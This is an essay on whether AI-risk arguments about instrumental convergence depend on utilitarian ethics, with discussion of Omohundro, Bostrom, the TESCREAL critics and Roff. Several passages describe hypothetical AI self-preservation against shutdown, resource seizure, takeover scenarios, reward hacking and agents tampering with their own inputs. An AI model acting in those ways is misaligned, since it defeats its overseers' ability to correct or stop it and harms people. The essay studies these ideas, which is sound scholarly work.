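# Do instrumental convergence arguments about AI presuppose utilitarian ethics?

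## The risk argument and the moral theory

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as survival, resources and power, are useful for a wide range of goals, so agents with quite different goals are likely to pursue them. The risk argument, made by a number of philosophers and computer scientists, uses this claim to conclude that a capable AI with the wrong goals would seek power over people, because power helps with almost any goal. Utilitarianism is the moral theory that one ought to bring about the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's equally, where welfare is how well a life goes for the one living it. Several critics treat the fear of a power-seeking AI as a product of utilitarian ethics, or as a sign that the people who voice it are utilitarians. Judging whether someone who accepts the risk argument must also accept any part of utilitarianism requires a fairly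 exact account of both.

### Different goals, the same means

An agent's final goals are what it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are what it wants only as a means to something else. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend), illustrates the difference with plane tickets. Passengers all have tickets because they want to get somewhere, not because they share a special urge to buy tickets. The risk argument applies the same reasoning to power, which a machine could seek without wanting it for its own sake.

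The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early and influential version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a harmless goal is not enough to make an AI harmless. He expected advanced AI systems of any design to show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless the designers counteract them. Such systems would try to understand and improve themselves, keep their goals from changing, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

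Omohundro's favourite case, in the talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot that plays chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, which is a very bad outcome for a robot that values only chess. So if it can foresee being switched off and can prevent it, it will. The same reasoning applies to protecting goals. An agent that loves books has reason to guard against an arsonist who could turn it into a burner of books, since its later self would undo everything it now wants. Space, time, matter and free energy help with nearly any goal, and nothing in a goal about chess counts against taking them from others. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He also expected such a system to end up representing its goal as a utility function, a term he took from economics for a set of numbers that represents one agent's preferences,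 whatever they are about.

Four years later, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the two theses that many later writers start from. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that in principle almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An extremely intelligent mind could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate ever more decimal places of pi. The thesis concerns only what is possible, and Bostrom added in a note that it does not imply engineers would find it easy to give a machine whatever goal they liked.

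Bostrom was careful to keep moral insight out of his definition of intelligence. The philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't mind the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no side, because he needed only that such a man might still plan brilliantly. He argued similarly that even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might be a superb planner and lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

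The second thesis is instrumental convergence itself. In Bostrom's version, there are several things whose attainment would make an agent more likely to reach its goal, for many different final goals and in many different situations, and this implies that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed five:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent that is still around next year can go on working for its goal.
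- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent that still has the same final goal next year will go on trying to reach it.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning makes for better decisions.
- **Technological perfection.** Better technology gets more of what the agent wants out of the same inputs.
- **Resource acquisition.** Matter, energy and time can serve almost any project.

All of these have exceptions, many of which he pointed out himself. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a rock to settle on, then digests part of its brain, which it has little further use for. Competition also complicates things, since an agent that arrives late may find that its rivals have already taken everything within reach.

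Modest goals offer only limited protection. Bostrom considered a maximizer, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value by its own measure, whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep spending resources on checking that there are 32, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded and nothing else it could do is worth more to it. People matter here only as possible threats or as materials, since they "certainly constitute physical resources". The pi-calculating machine cooperates with people while that yields the most decimals, and stops if it comes to expect more decimals without them.

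There is a gap between the two halves of Bostrom's statement. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that certain things would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will actually pursue them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So we can infer that an agent will pursue something useful only if it has no strong competing concern. Arbital's entry contains a similar caution that convergence holds for most goals by default but allows special cases. For example, someone who treasures a particular oak will not cut it down for timber, however useful timber is to everybody else. Whether real AI systems will care enough about people to hold back is open and contested, but that question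 is about what goals machines will have, and one can dispute it without settling any question in moral theory.

The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer. A well-meaning team builds a machine far more capable than any person but makes a mistake in designing its goals, so its one final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It could make more with more factories and more energy, and with nobody able to switch it off or alter its goal, so it sets about securing all of these. Without any malice, it turns the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip works. Bostrom (2003) told the story in a few sentences in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, well before he had a name for instrumental convergence. According to *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a website for alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had mentioned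 such a machine on a mailing list, and has since complained that people drew the wrong lesson from it. They pictured a machine obeying a foolish order, when he meant one whose own inner workings had somehow led it to a goal that nobody gave it.

### Utilitarianism in five parts

Utilitarianism fits into one sentence, but the sentence contains several claims, and a person can hold some of them and reject the rest.

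The first claim of utilitarianism is that only outcomes matter to whether an act is right, a view called consequentialism. Someone who thinks it is wrong to break a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good rejects this claim, and so rejects utilitarianism.

The second claim is about what makes an outcome good. Utilitarians say only welfare does, but other consequentialists can disagree. In 1903, G. E. Moore thought a beautiful world was better than an ugly one even if no one would ever see either. On this view, beauty has value apart from any benefit to anyone.

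Third, everyone's welfare counts equally. A stranger's broken leg is as bad as one's own child's if it hurts as much and harms the person's life as much. A rational egoist, who holds that each agent has most reason to do what is best for itself, can keep the first two claims in some form and reject this one.

Fourth, the theory adds welfare up. Suppose one policy would leave three people with welfare of 10, 10 and 10, and another would leave them with 20, 11 and 1. The totals are 30 and 32:

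$$10 + 10 + 10 = 30 \qquad\qquad 20 + 11 + 1 = 32$$

A utilitarian prefers the second policy. Someone who gives priority to the worst off may well prefer the first, even while agreeing that only welfare matters and that no one's welfare counts for more because of who they are.

The last claim, that one *ought* to bring about the largest sum, turns the others into a theory of conduct. A ranking of outcomes does not by itself imply that anyone has a duty to act on it. Someone can believe that the world would go best if they gave away half their income and still deny that they have a duty to do so. *The Cluelessness Objection*, an article from an online guide to utilitarianism, includes this duty in its opening description of the theory, which it says "directs us to promote overall well-being".

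### What the paperclip maximizer shares, and what it lacks

The machine in the story does resemble a utilitarian in two ways. It chooses by outcomes alone, so no act is off limits in itself, and it would break a promise whenever doing so meant more paperclips. It also aims for the outcome it ranks highest and never settles for one that is merely good enough. People who find utilitarianism chilling often do so because of these two features, so the story unsurprisingly reminds them of it.

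The paperclip maximizer even resembles a utilitarian in adding things up, with each paperclip counting for one, but the adding is specific to this example. Arbital's entry also describes a machine whose goal is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. That machine has nothing to sum, yet it too would have reason to build fortresses around the button and stockpile energy to maintain them.

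The rest of the theory is missing. The maximizer's ranking has no place for welfare, its own included, unless welfare happens to affect the supply of paperclips. A planet covered in paperclips, with nobody left alive on it, contains no welfare at all, so a utilitarian would score it at zero; the machine may rank it above every world with people in it. Equal counting is missing as well, since the machine does not count people in the first place. (Whether this makes it a kind of egoist is a further question, and a less simple one than it looks.)

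The story also involves no claim about what anyone morally ought to do, although writers on the subject do use the word "should". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced his argument to the point that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play once you are turned off, you should try to stay on. This "should" means only that an action serves a given end, whether or not the end is worth anything, as when we say that a burglar should wear gloves. Bostrom drew the same distinction when he set aside whether a machine's behaviour would be morally justifiable and asked only what the machine would do.

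The thesis also applies to machines with benevolent goals. Alongside paperclips, diamonds and the button, Arbital's entry includes a superintelligence whose goal is a flourishing civilization full of happy beings, which is about as close to a utilitarian machine as the literature on convergence gets. It too would seek matter and energy, to build a larger and happier civilization. A utilitarian machine is therefore one case among many, and, in line with the entry's heading "Claims about instrumental convergence are not ethical claims," the thesis would lose very little if nobody had ever thought of utilitarianism.

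Some of the confusion comes from the word "consequentialist". Writers on alignment routinely use it for any system that picks actions by their predicted results, and Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* applies it to a chess program that searches many moves ahead. In ethics, the word refers to a view about what makes acts right, which a chess program does not hold. A reader who knows only the ethical sense will naturally think these writers are describing a machine with a moral theory.

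Writers can also slip from prediction into moral language without mentioning utilitarianism. A 2018 blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, summarized Omohundro's paper as the view that a goal-seeking system's goals "will always justify the means". Omohundro's claim was that the system would *use* the means. The blogger may have meant only that, but justification is a moral notion, so the wording makes the machine seem to have bad ethics when it need not have any ethics at all.

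To show that the risk argument presupposes utilitarian ethics, a critic has to find where it depends on welfare, equal counting, or a moral "ought". That might be in the premises about how machines will behave, in the further judgment that losing control to a machine would be a catastrophe, or in the convictions of the people who make the argument. A critic who is right about one of these could still be wrong about the other two.

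## What the critics say

The best-known criticism comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction. Their 2024 paper in *First Monday* is about seven overlapping ideologies, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL. It deals mostly with why anyone wants to build such powerful machines, rather than with instrumental convergence.

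### The motive for building AGI

In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres point out that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods. They argue that nobody can properly test artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imagined system more intelligent than anything that exists, for safety because it is so undefined. They ask why so many people in the field treat building it as a goal that needs no defence. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page on which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper, gives their answer that "the normative framework that motivates much of this goal" has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They add that racism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, whose members use "the language of 'safety' and 'benefiting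 humanity' to evade accountability".

The seven ideologies vary widely. Transhumanists want people to use technology to outgrow the human condition, and Extropianism was an early, libertarian form of that movement. Singularitarians expect self-improving machines to overtake us soon, and cosmists hope that our posthuman descendants will spread through the universe and re-engineer it. Rationalism here means a community devoted to better reasoning that formed around the blog LessWrong, not the philosophical tradition associated with Descartes. Effective Altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible, and longtermists consider improving the very long-term future a leading moral priority.

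The acronym TESCREAL began as a shorthand. In a 2023 public conversation with Gebru, published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalled that the draft had become unwieldy because mentioning one person could mean listing most of the ideologies. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had participated in the Extropian movement, had close ties to Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

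Torres also explained the link to eugenics, which has two waves. First-wave eugenicists tried to change a population over many generations by controlling who had children. The second wave began in the 1970s, when genetic engineering let people imagine redesigning individuals directly. Transhumanism connects the two. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaia's digest of the paper. Globaia also notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views the digest describes, and that many people who work on AI don't realize they are anywhere near them.

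This history concerns the hopes of people who want AGI, but Gebru connects it to fears about AGI as well. At the Truthdig event she called utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", because the same people promise one and warn of the other, and in both cases conclude that they must be the ones to take charge. Her example was Elon Musk, who signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and then announced his own AI company. In *Whose Safety?*, Ahmed et al. (2026) apply the thesis to the AI safety movement. They argue that the threat of apocalypse has not stopped its members from trying to build AGI, but instead "animates their quest to develop it first".

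This account plausibly explains how a warning can also serve as a sales pitch, but it describes only how some people use the risk argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who appears in the critics' texts as the most extreme of the "doomers", starts from the same fear and concludes that nobody should build AGI. He and many who share his fears could also accept the complaint that nobody can test AGI for safety.

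### Two senses of existential risk

Torres's 2023 Truthdig essay, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, addresses the risk argument itself and opens by stating it fairly. According to the argument, a misaligned AGI would destroy us without hating us, because our bodies contain "atoms which it can use for something else". People would be raw material for its goals, "whatever they happen to be", a phrase that leaves those goals entirely open. Torres attributes no moral theory to the machine here, and the word "utilitarian" does not appear in the essay.

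Torres's objection begins with two senses of the term "existential risk". In the everyday sense, which Torres calls "colloquial", it means a threat of human extinction. In the technical sense, which Torres calls "canonical", it means a threat to humanity's long-term potential. A thermonuclear war might kill billions without being an existential catastrophe in the technical sense, because the survivors could rebuild. Torres cites a study estimating that about 3 billion people would survive a war between the United States and Russia.

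The question then is what "potential" means. Torres writes that for the people who introduced the technical sense, it means a race of superior posthumans, the colonization of space, and enormous numbers of happy digital people living in computer simulations. Bostrom estimated their number at 10^58. He also once defined existential risk in terms of "technological maturity", a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. Torres calls the vision a "nonstarter", doubts that most people would mourn simulated people who were never born, and complains that its designers gave almost no thought to what Muslims, feminists or disabled people, among others, might want from the future.

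The definition itself assumes less than this suggests. It would still work if someone took humanity's potential to be many more generations living decently on an earth in good condition. Torres's complaint applies to the future that Bostrom and others had in mind, which is also the future that gives the enormous numbers.

Torres takes a different view of extinction in the everyday sense. Torres writes that "of course you should" care whether AGI threatens to cause it, because "you, your family and friends and everyone else would die a terrible death". A reader can find that reason compelling without being a utilitarian or having any view about digital people. The essay therefore contains a reason to care about the risk argument that doesn't depend on the ideology Torres attacks.

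Torres argues that the catastrophe is implausible because nobody has explained how an AGI could kill everyone. Bostrom once sketched a scenario in which tiny self-replicating factories, spread undetected around the globe, release nerve gas or "target-seeking mosquito-like robots" at a set moment. Yudkowsky has described an infection that makes people suggestible, and bacteria made of diamond-like material that hide in the bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. Torres thinks extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence and finds none here.

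One defence Torres considers is that a superintelligence could invent technologies that would look like magic to us, as an aeroplane would to a Neanderthal, so our failure to name the weapon proves nothing. Torres replies that once we allow magic, anything is possible, so perhaps the AGI magically destroys us and perhaps it doesn't. The usual response is that a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to name the winning move. Torres has a decent answer, which is that chess has fixed rules and a contest against unknown technology has none.

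The objection is a serious problem for anyone who offers these scenarios as forecasts. It is less damaging to the risk argument, whose conclusion is that a machine would seek power over people, which it might do by ordinary means and without killing everyone. Torres adds that the arguments about what an AGI would want belong to "mere human frameworks" that may fail for a mind so unlike ours. This is a deeper objection, but it is a doubt about whether we can predict such minds at all, which Kantians and utilitarians can both share.

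The other defence uses expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it is. On this defence, we should worry about the scenarios even if they are very unlikely, because the loss would be so great. Torres answers that by this reasoning you should also never sneeze again if somebody warned you that your next sneeze would blow up the universe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger gets five dollars by threatening to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe. It is a serious problem for anyone whose case rests on a tiny probability. But the loss in the defence as Torres states it is "everyone on Earth dying", so even this calculation doesn't include future people.

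Utilitarian assumptions do enter when the question is what losses to accept to prevent AGI. Someone on Twitter asked Yudkowsky how many people may die to prevent it, and he replied that there should be enough survivors to form a viable population, since then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres quotes this as evidence that belief in a vast future leads some people to accept terrible losses now, and it is good evidence, at least in Yudkowsky's case. A person who feared AGI only because it might kill everyone now alive would find it much harder to accept most of them dying to stop it.

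### Longtermism as "ideological cover"

The word "utilitarian" is prominent in the work of Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research and Oxford. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk given in April 2026, Crary (2026) argues that AI companies use philanthropy to launder their reputations and that longtermism is their main means of doing so. In her view, because longtermists present AGI as humanity's most important philanthropic project, the companies can treat worker exploitation, biased systems and heavy energy use as minor by comparison. She notes that Musk called a longtermist book "a close match for my philosophy" in 2022, and that wealthy technologists have funded several of the institutes where longtermists and their allies work.

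Crary then argues that longtermism fails as a moral theory. Longtermists, she says, offer "consequentialist arguments that equate value with wellbeing and so count as utilitarian doctrines". They treat wellbeing as a quantity comparable across places and times, and rank possible futures by the total. Total utilitarianism leads to what philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion, that a very large population of people whose lives are barely tolerable is better than a smaller one whose members live well. It also seems to license great suffering now for the sake of a big enough future, which Crary illustrates with Thanos, the Marvel villain who kills on a vast scale to bring about his utopia. She also objects to the method, because many injustices are visible only to someone who knows the history of the institutions that produce them, and adding up wellbeing from an abstract standpoint leaves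 that history out.

These are real objections to total utilitarianism, and philosophers have argued over the Repugnant Conclusion for decades. In her talk, Crary presents Bostrom's claim that non-aligned superintelligent machines are the biggest existential risk only as a step in his career, after a 2003 article that made a utilitarian case for reducing such risks. She does not discuss why a machine would seek power.

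Crary doubts that today's language models are on the way to becoming agents. Agency, in her view, involves "the ability to step back from impulses to believe or do things" and to ask whether one should. Her doubt isn't an objection to the risk argument, because that argument doesn't require a machine with this ability. Omohundro's chess robot only has to plan, and a machine could plan well without ever questioning its goal. Crary directs her doubt at a different idea, that AI systems will soon improve themselves explosively, and it is relevant there.

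Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, go further into the arithmetic. They wrote the paper for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that investigates the effects of automated systems on people, and they say plainly that they take long-term risks seriously. Their complaint is about calculations in which a small probability meets an enormous number of future people. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, and suppose that a trillion people would otherwise have lived in the future (the figures are only for illustration). Counting the 8 billion people now alive, and then counting the future people, gives two very different expected losses:

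$$0.01 \times 8 \text{ billion} = 80 \text{ million} \qquad\qquad 0.01 \times 1 \text{ trillion} = 10 \text{ billion}$$

The figure on the right is larger than the world's present population. Loi and colleagues object that anyone who reasons with it will find that almost nothing done for people alive today can compete. Larger guesses about the future can make the imbalance arbitrarily extreme.

They distrust the calculation partly because its probabilities come from asking experts about something that has never happened, whereas the odds of a coin toss come from many tosses. The method may also favour dangers that are easy to model. Loi and colleagues describe another possible disaster, in which violations of human rights erode democracy, governments then fail to cooperate, and humanity cannot deal with the threats it faces. They think this is about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned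 AI, and say that longtermists give it far less attention. They admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

Loi and colleagues' moral objection is that rights and dignity do not fit into the sum at all. They argue that other moral views lose out because they are "less mathematically tractable", and that the apparently neutral framework becomes "a device to unleash utilitarian dominance over other ways of thinking about ethics". Some longtermists have tried to defend their view without assuming consequentialism, but Loi and colleagues reject the attempt in a note because it still treats people as bearers of value, whereas a follower of Kant would treat them as ends in themselves.

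They also accept that future individuals matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world. They list human extinction and "domination by unaligned AI" among outcomes that almost everyone agrees are bad, which is close to Torres's answer about extinction in the everyday sense. These critics mostly attack the value that longtermists place on a vast future, and they seldom say that the reasoning about power-seeking machines is itself utilitarian.

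### Four claims under one charge

In conversation, the critics come closest to saying that instrumental convergence arguments presuppose utilitarian ethics. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that a "utilitarian maximizing, some sort of utility thing" runs through the whole TESCREAL bundle. Torres agreed that utilitarianism was hugely influential, but granted that one need not be a utilitarian to be a transhumanist, an effective altruist "or even a longtermist". Torres then described utilitarianism as "maximizing value, whatever it is we value", whether happiness or jazz concerts.

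A good deal turns on that description. A utilitarian cares about jazz concerts only so far as they make lives go better. If maximizing anything at all is enough to make someone a utilitarian, then the paperclip maximizer is one, and so is a collector who will do anything to own every stamp ever printed. It was an offhand remark in a live discussion, and it would be unfair to build much on it. But it shows how easily "utilitarian" can slide from a theory about welfare to any sort of maximizing, and once it has done so the charge can mean at least four things:

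1. An outcome-maximizing machine is itself a utilitarian.
2. The risk argument grew out of utilitarian thought.
3. The importance of the argument depends on utilitarian arithmetic about future people.
4. The argument's picture of intelligence is a utilitarian picture of reason.

The claim about the machine concerns what sort of agent it would be, so the evidence has to come from its goals and how it makes choices. Heather Roff has argued for something like this claim in the case of machines that learn by maximizing reward, but the critics above have not. The reason Torres gave at the event for leaving longtermism resembles the risk argument. Torres had read about utopian movements that turned violent and noticed that many of them combined a utopian vision with "a kind of broadly utilitarian mode of moral reasoning". If the end is utopia and the end justifies the means, Torres asked, "what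 means are off the table?" People who fear the paperclip maximizer ask the same question about a machine, and they see an agent with an overriding goal and no limits on how it pursues it as a danger.

The claim about origins is historical, and the critics have offered some evidence for it. Torres pointed out that Bostrom first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms and a year later widened the definition to include "explicit utilitarian considerations", and Crary gives a similar account. But both are discussing the concept of existential risk, and they have less to say about where the reasoning about means and ends came from. Omohundro, for one, took his framework from economics. Probability theory owes a good deal to questions about gambling, but actuaries can use it without being gamblers. Similarly, even a complete history of the instrumental convergence argument would settle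 little about whether it is sound.

Most of the critics' material supports the claim about importance. Gebru gave a clear example from more than ten years before the event. Someone who had been to an effective altruism conference told her that even a tiny chance of a superintelligent machine wanting to exterminate us made preventing it the most important thing to do, "because there will be so many people in the future". That argument does depend on counting future people. The strong form of the claim is that the risk would not matter without counting them, and the weak form is only that it would not outrank poverty, climate change and everything else. Torres's answer about extinction in the everyday sense refutes the strong form. There is a strong case for the weak form when the probability is very small.

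The best material for the claim about reason is a definition and an aside. Loi and colleagues write that many effective altruists hold "a narrow view of human reason" drawn from decision theory and economics. Gebru said that Rationalists seem to want people to act like robots, and Torres illustrated the point with one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, a choice between one person enduring fifty years of torture and an unimaginably large number of people each getting an eyelash in the eye. On the view Torres was describing, a really rational person chooses the torture because the tiny discomforts add up to more. The example contains two ideas. One is that a rational person should calculate and not trust to feeling, which a ruthless egoist could also believe. The other, which is the utilitarian part, is that small harms to many people can add up to outweigh a great harm to one.

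### Brennan's reply

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), the essayist Ozy Brennan answers Gebru and Torres, writing mainly about Torres, who has published more on the subject. Brennan begins by granting that the acronym is useful. Yudkowsky thinks AI will probably wipe us out, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks it may be the best invention in history and that people who delay it have blood on their hands. Yet both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI is among the technologies that matter most, and that intelligences descended from us can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both take liberal democracy for granted, and writes that you would describe liberal democracy to explain American politics to a medieval peasant.

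But Brennan says Torres seldom distinguishes between "people's beliefs and the premises behind the conversations they're having". People can take part in a debate without believing everything it takes for granted. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, just as someone can argue about tax rates in a democracy while preferring a king. Of the four shared assumptions Brennan lists, only the one about spreading across the stars is a moral claim, and none mentions welfare or adding it up.

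Torres had already conceded part of this at the Truthdig event, saying that one can be an effective altruist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian. A defender of the 2024 paper could also say that it is about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI, and that an ideology can steer an industry even if few people in it accept all of it. That seems right, but it defends the paper better than it defends the Truthdig essay, where Torres calls Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "TESCREALists" and then says what TESCREALists want. An ideology's influence on the industry also would not show that a particular argument depends on that ideology's premises.

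Brennan also denies that people who worry about AI are relying on tiny probabilities, since they generally expect powerful AI before 2100. Brennan writes that hardly anybody gives the invention of AI a one-in-a-billion chance and reorganizes their life around it for the sake of potential digital minds. Philosophers do discuss Pascal's mugging, but mostly as a paradox they would like to escape. Brennan compares Yudkowsky's readiness to risk nuclear war to the calculations governments have made since 1945, and adds that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research but does not explain how anyone would enforce it without the threat of force. The comparison only partly helps Yudkowsky, because few governments have justified such risks by the chance of reaching the stars.

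Brennan thinks the disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is really about facts. People who think AI could drive us extinct within thirty years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan says. Brennan's own discussion of climate change shows that this is too strong. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at about one in a thousand. Brennan says that someone who is not a longtermist should perhaps give the problem a bit more priority than we do now, whereas a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. The facts are the same for both, so the difference must come from their philosophy. The same would hold for AI at similar odds. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next thirty years at one in five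 has ample reason to worry without counting future generations, but at one in a million, most of the case for making it a top priority would depend on them.

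## Is a reward-maximizing machine a utilitarian?

In *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), Heather Roff argues that a machine built with reinforcement learning, a common way of training machines by rewarding them, is "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian". A hedonist thinks that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse, and an act utilitarian judges each act directly by whether it brings about the greatest total welfare.

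Roff also argues that "utility" means the same thing in ethics as in mathematics. If she is right about that, her conclusion applies well beyond reinforcement learning, because Omohundro expected any advanced system to end up representing its goal as a utility function.

### How reinforcement learning works

Roff's example is a machine that plays chess. The state is the position on the board, and an action is a legal move. After the machine moves, its opponent replies, and the game enters a new state. The machine also receives a reward, which is only a number, perhaps 1 for winning a game and 0 the rest of the time. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. The machine learns by trying moves, seeing what reward follows, and adjusting its policy.

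Since rewards arrive at different times, the machine needs a way to compare a reward now with a reward later. The usual method is to shrink each later reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and then add everything up:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4 + \cdots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward from the next step, $r_2$ the reward from the step after that, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 12 that comes two steps later is worth 0.81 × 12 = 9.72, so the machine takes an immediate reward of 10 instead. If γ is 0.95, the later reward is worth 10.83, so the machine waits for it. The best policy has the highest expected discounted total. The value of a state is the expected discounted total from that state on, so an early position in a game can have a high value even though it brings no reward itself.

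Roff quotes the standard textbook, in which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write that the learner's "sole objective is to maximize the total reward it receives in the long run". A trained machine may not have this objective. Reward shapes the policy during training, but the finished policy might win at chess without representing reward at all. Roff assumes that the machine does pursue its reward, the assumption most favourable to her conclusion.

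### Roff's comparison

Roff finds the same logic in utilitarianism. A utilitarian, like the chess machine, chooses an act by the future it leads to. Both need a standard for judging futures that doesn't simply define the good as whatever has value. Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used pleasure and pain, and the machine uses reward. Neither agent can change what counts as good. The chess machine cannot decide that losing counts as winning, and a utilitarian cannot make cruelty good by approving of it. Both also try to maximize the good.

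Some utilitarians would object that their theory is a standard for judging acts, not a method for choosing them. In *Modern utilitarianism*, the philosopher John Broome explains that someone who judges each act by its results can still think people should make a rule of keeping promises and should care more for those they love, because a world of constant calculators would be less happy. Roff replies that the standard and the method are hard to separate without inconsistency. The objection may not weaken her argument much, because the machine need not calculate before every act either. Once it has learned a good policy, it can follow that policy, much as a utilitarian might follow a good habit.

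Roff thinks this similarity explains why machines go wrong in ways that moral philosophers will recognize. One familiar problem in AI safety is side effects. A machine whose reward depends on only one aspect of the world will be indifferent to everything else, so a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase on the way. Roff compares this to the old complaint that utilitarians violate people's rights. The comparison is loose, because a utilitarian who violates someone's rights has at least counted the harm and judged that a greater good outweighs it, while the robot's reward leaves out the vase entirely.

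Another problem is reward hacking, in which a machine collects reward in a way its designers never intended. For example, a cleaning robot that gets reward whenever its camera shows no dirt could collect a great deal by covering the camera. Roff says that nothing has gone wrong from the robot's side, since its goal was to get more reward. She compares this to Bentham's remark that pushpin, a simple children's game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. If only pleasure counts, nobody can object to where it came from. We object to a father who plays pushpin and ignores his children only because we have another goal in mind for him.

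Roff's last comparison is with the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined as an objection to hedonism. The machine could give you any experiences you liked, indistinguishable from real life, while you floated in a tank. If only pleasure mattered, you should plug in for good. Nozick thought most of us would not want to, and that something besides pleasure must therefore matter. Roff is unsurprised that the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau found something similar in artificial agents. Their reward-seeking agents altered their own inputs when given the chance, using what Ring and Orseau called a "delusion box".

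### Whose reward counts

The textbook sentence Roff quotes is about the reward *the machine* receives. Suppose the machine can choose between two actions. Action A gives it a reward of 10 and lowers the welfare of each of two people by 5 units. Action B gives it a reward of 4 and raises each person's welfare by 3 units. Suppose also, very generously, that the machine's reward is a kind of pleasure we can measure on the same scale as human welfare.

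| | Machine | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Action B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The machine picks A because its reward is 10 under A and 4 under B, while a utilitarian picks B because the total is 10 under B and 0 under A. If the reward is only a number and the machine feels nothing, the totals are −10 for A and 6 for B, and the utilitarian favours B by an even wider margin. A better learning algorithm would not bring the two closer, because the machine's objective leaves out the columns for Ann and Bob.

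Roff's illustrations have the same gap. She describes a utilitarian as someone who works out which option "will give her the most pleasure or happiness" and then takes it. To show how act utilitarianism goes wrong, she imagines jumping a queue because she thinks her time is worth more than other people's. But an act utilitarian would also count the other people in the queue. If everyone takes a minute to serve, jumping ahead of ten people saves her ten minutes and delays each of them by one, so the total wait is the same. Their annoyance then gives a utilitarian a reason to stay where she is, unless she is in a real hurry, in which case many people who aren't utilitarians would let her through.

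The same goes for the father who plays pushpin. Bentham was comparing amusements, and he did not think a man's amusement was more important than his children's misery. A utilitarian can condemn the father without any theory of higher pleasures by adding up what everyone in the house feels.

The experience machine is a harder case, because hedonists have to accept the awkward conclusion that life in the tank could be the best life for the person living it. But a hedonistic utilitarian still wouldn't tell a surgeon to plug in if she could relieve a great deal of pain by staying out. Utilitarians who aren't hedonists need not accept the awkward conclusion either. Many of them think that a person's life goes well when her preferences come true, whatever she feels about it. Broome's example is someone who wants her children to prosper after she is dead. If they do, she gets what she wanted but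 feels no satisfaction. Similarly, someone who wants her children to be well, not just to believe that they are, has a reason to stay out of the tank.

Roff sees most of this. She says that utilitarianism "is not a doctrine of egoism" and that utilitarians may have to judge from an impartial observer's standpoint. She says that a reinforcement learner has no moral sentiments and need not be in a world with other agents at all. Utilitarians such as Mill, she explains, relied on education and on people's social feelings to widen a person's concern from her own pleasure to everyone's. She describes this as the point where learners and utilitarians "begin to diverge slightly". But the widening is most of what makes utilitarianism a moral theory, and without it only the maximizing is left. (Whether a machine that seeks only its own reward is an egoist depends on whether the reward is good for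 it.)

She treats "ought" similarly. She writes that any objective a learner has comes with some implicit acknowledgement that it is good and that one ought to maximize it. Engineers who build a spam filter think that blocking spam is useful, but nobody thinks there is a duty to block as much spam as possible. Later she argues, following Hume, that an "ought" does not follow from an "is", so we cannot infer how a machine ought to act from anything it works out from its reward signals. That seems right, and it means that the learner has no view about what anyone morally ought to do.
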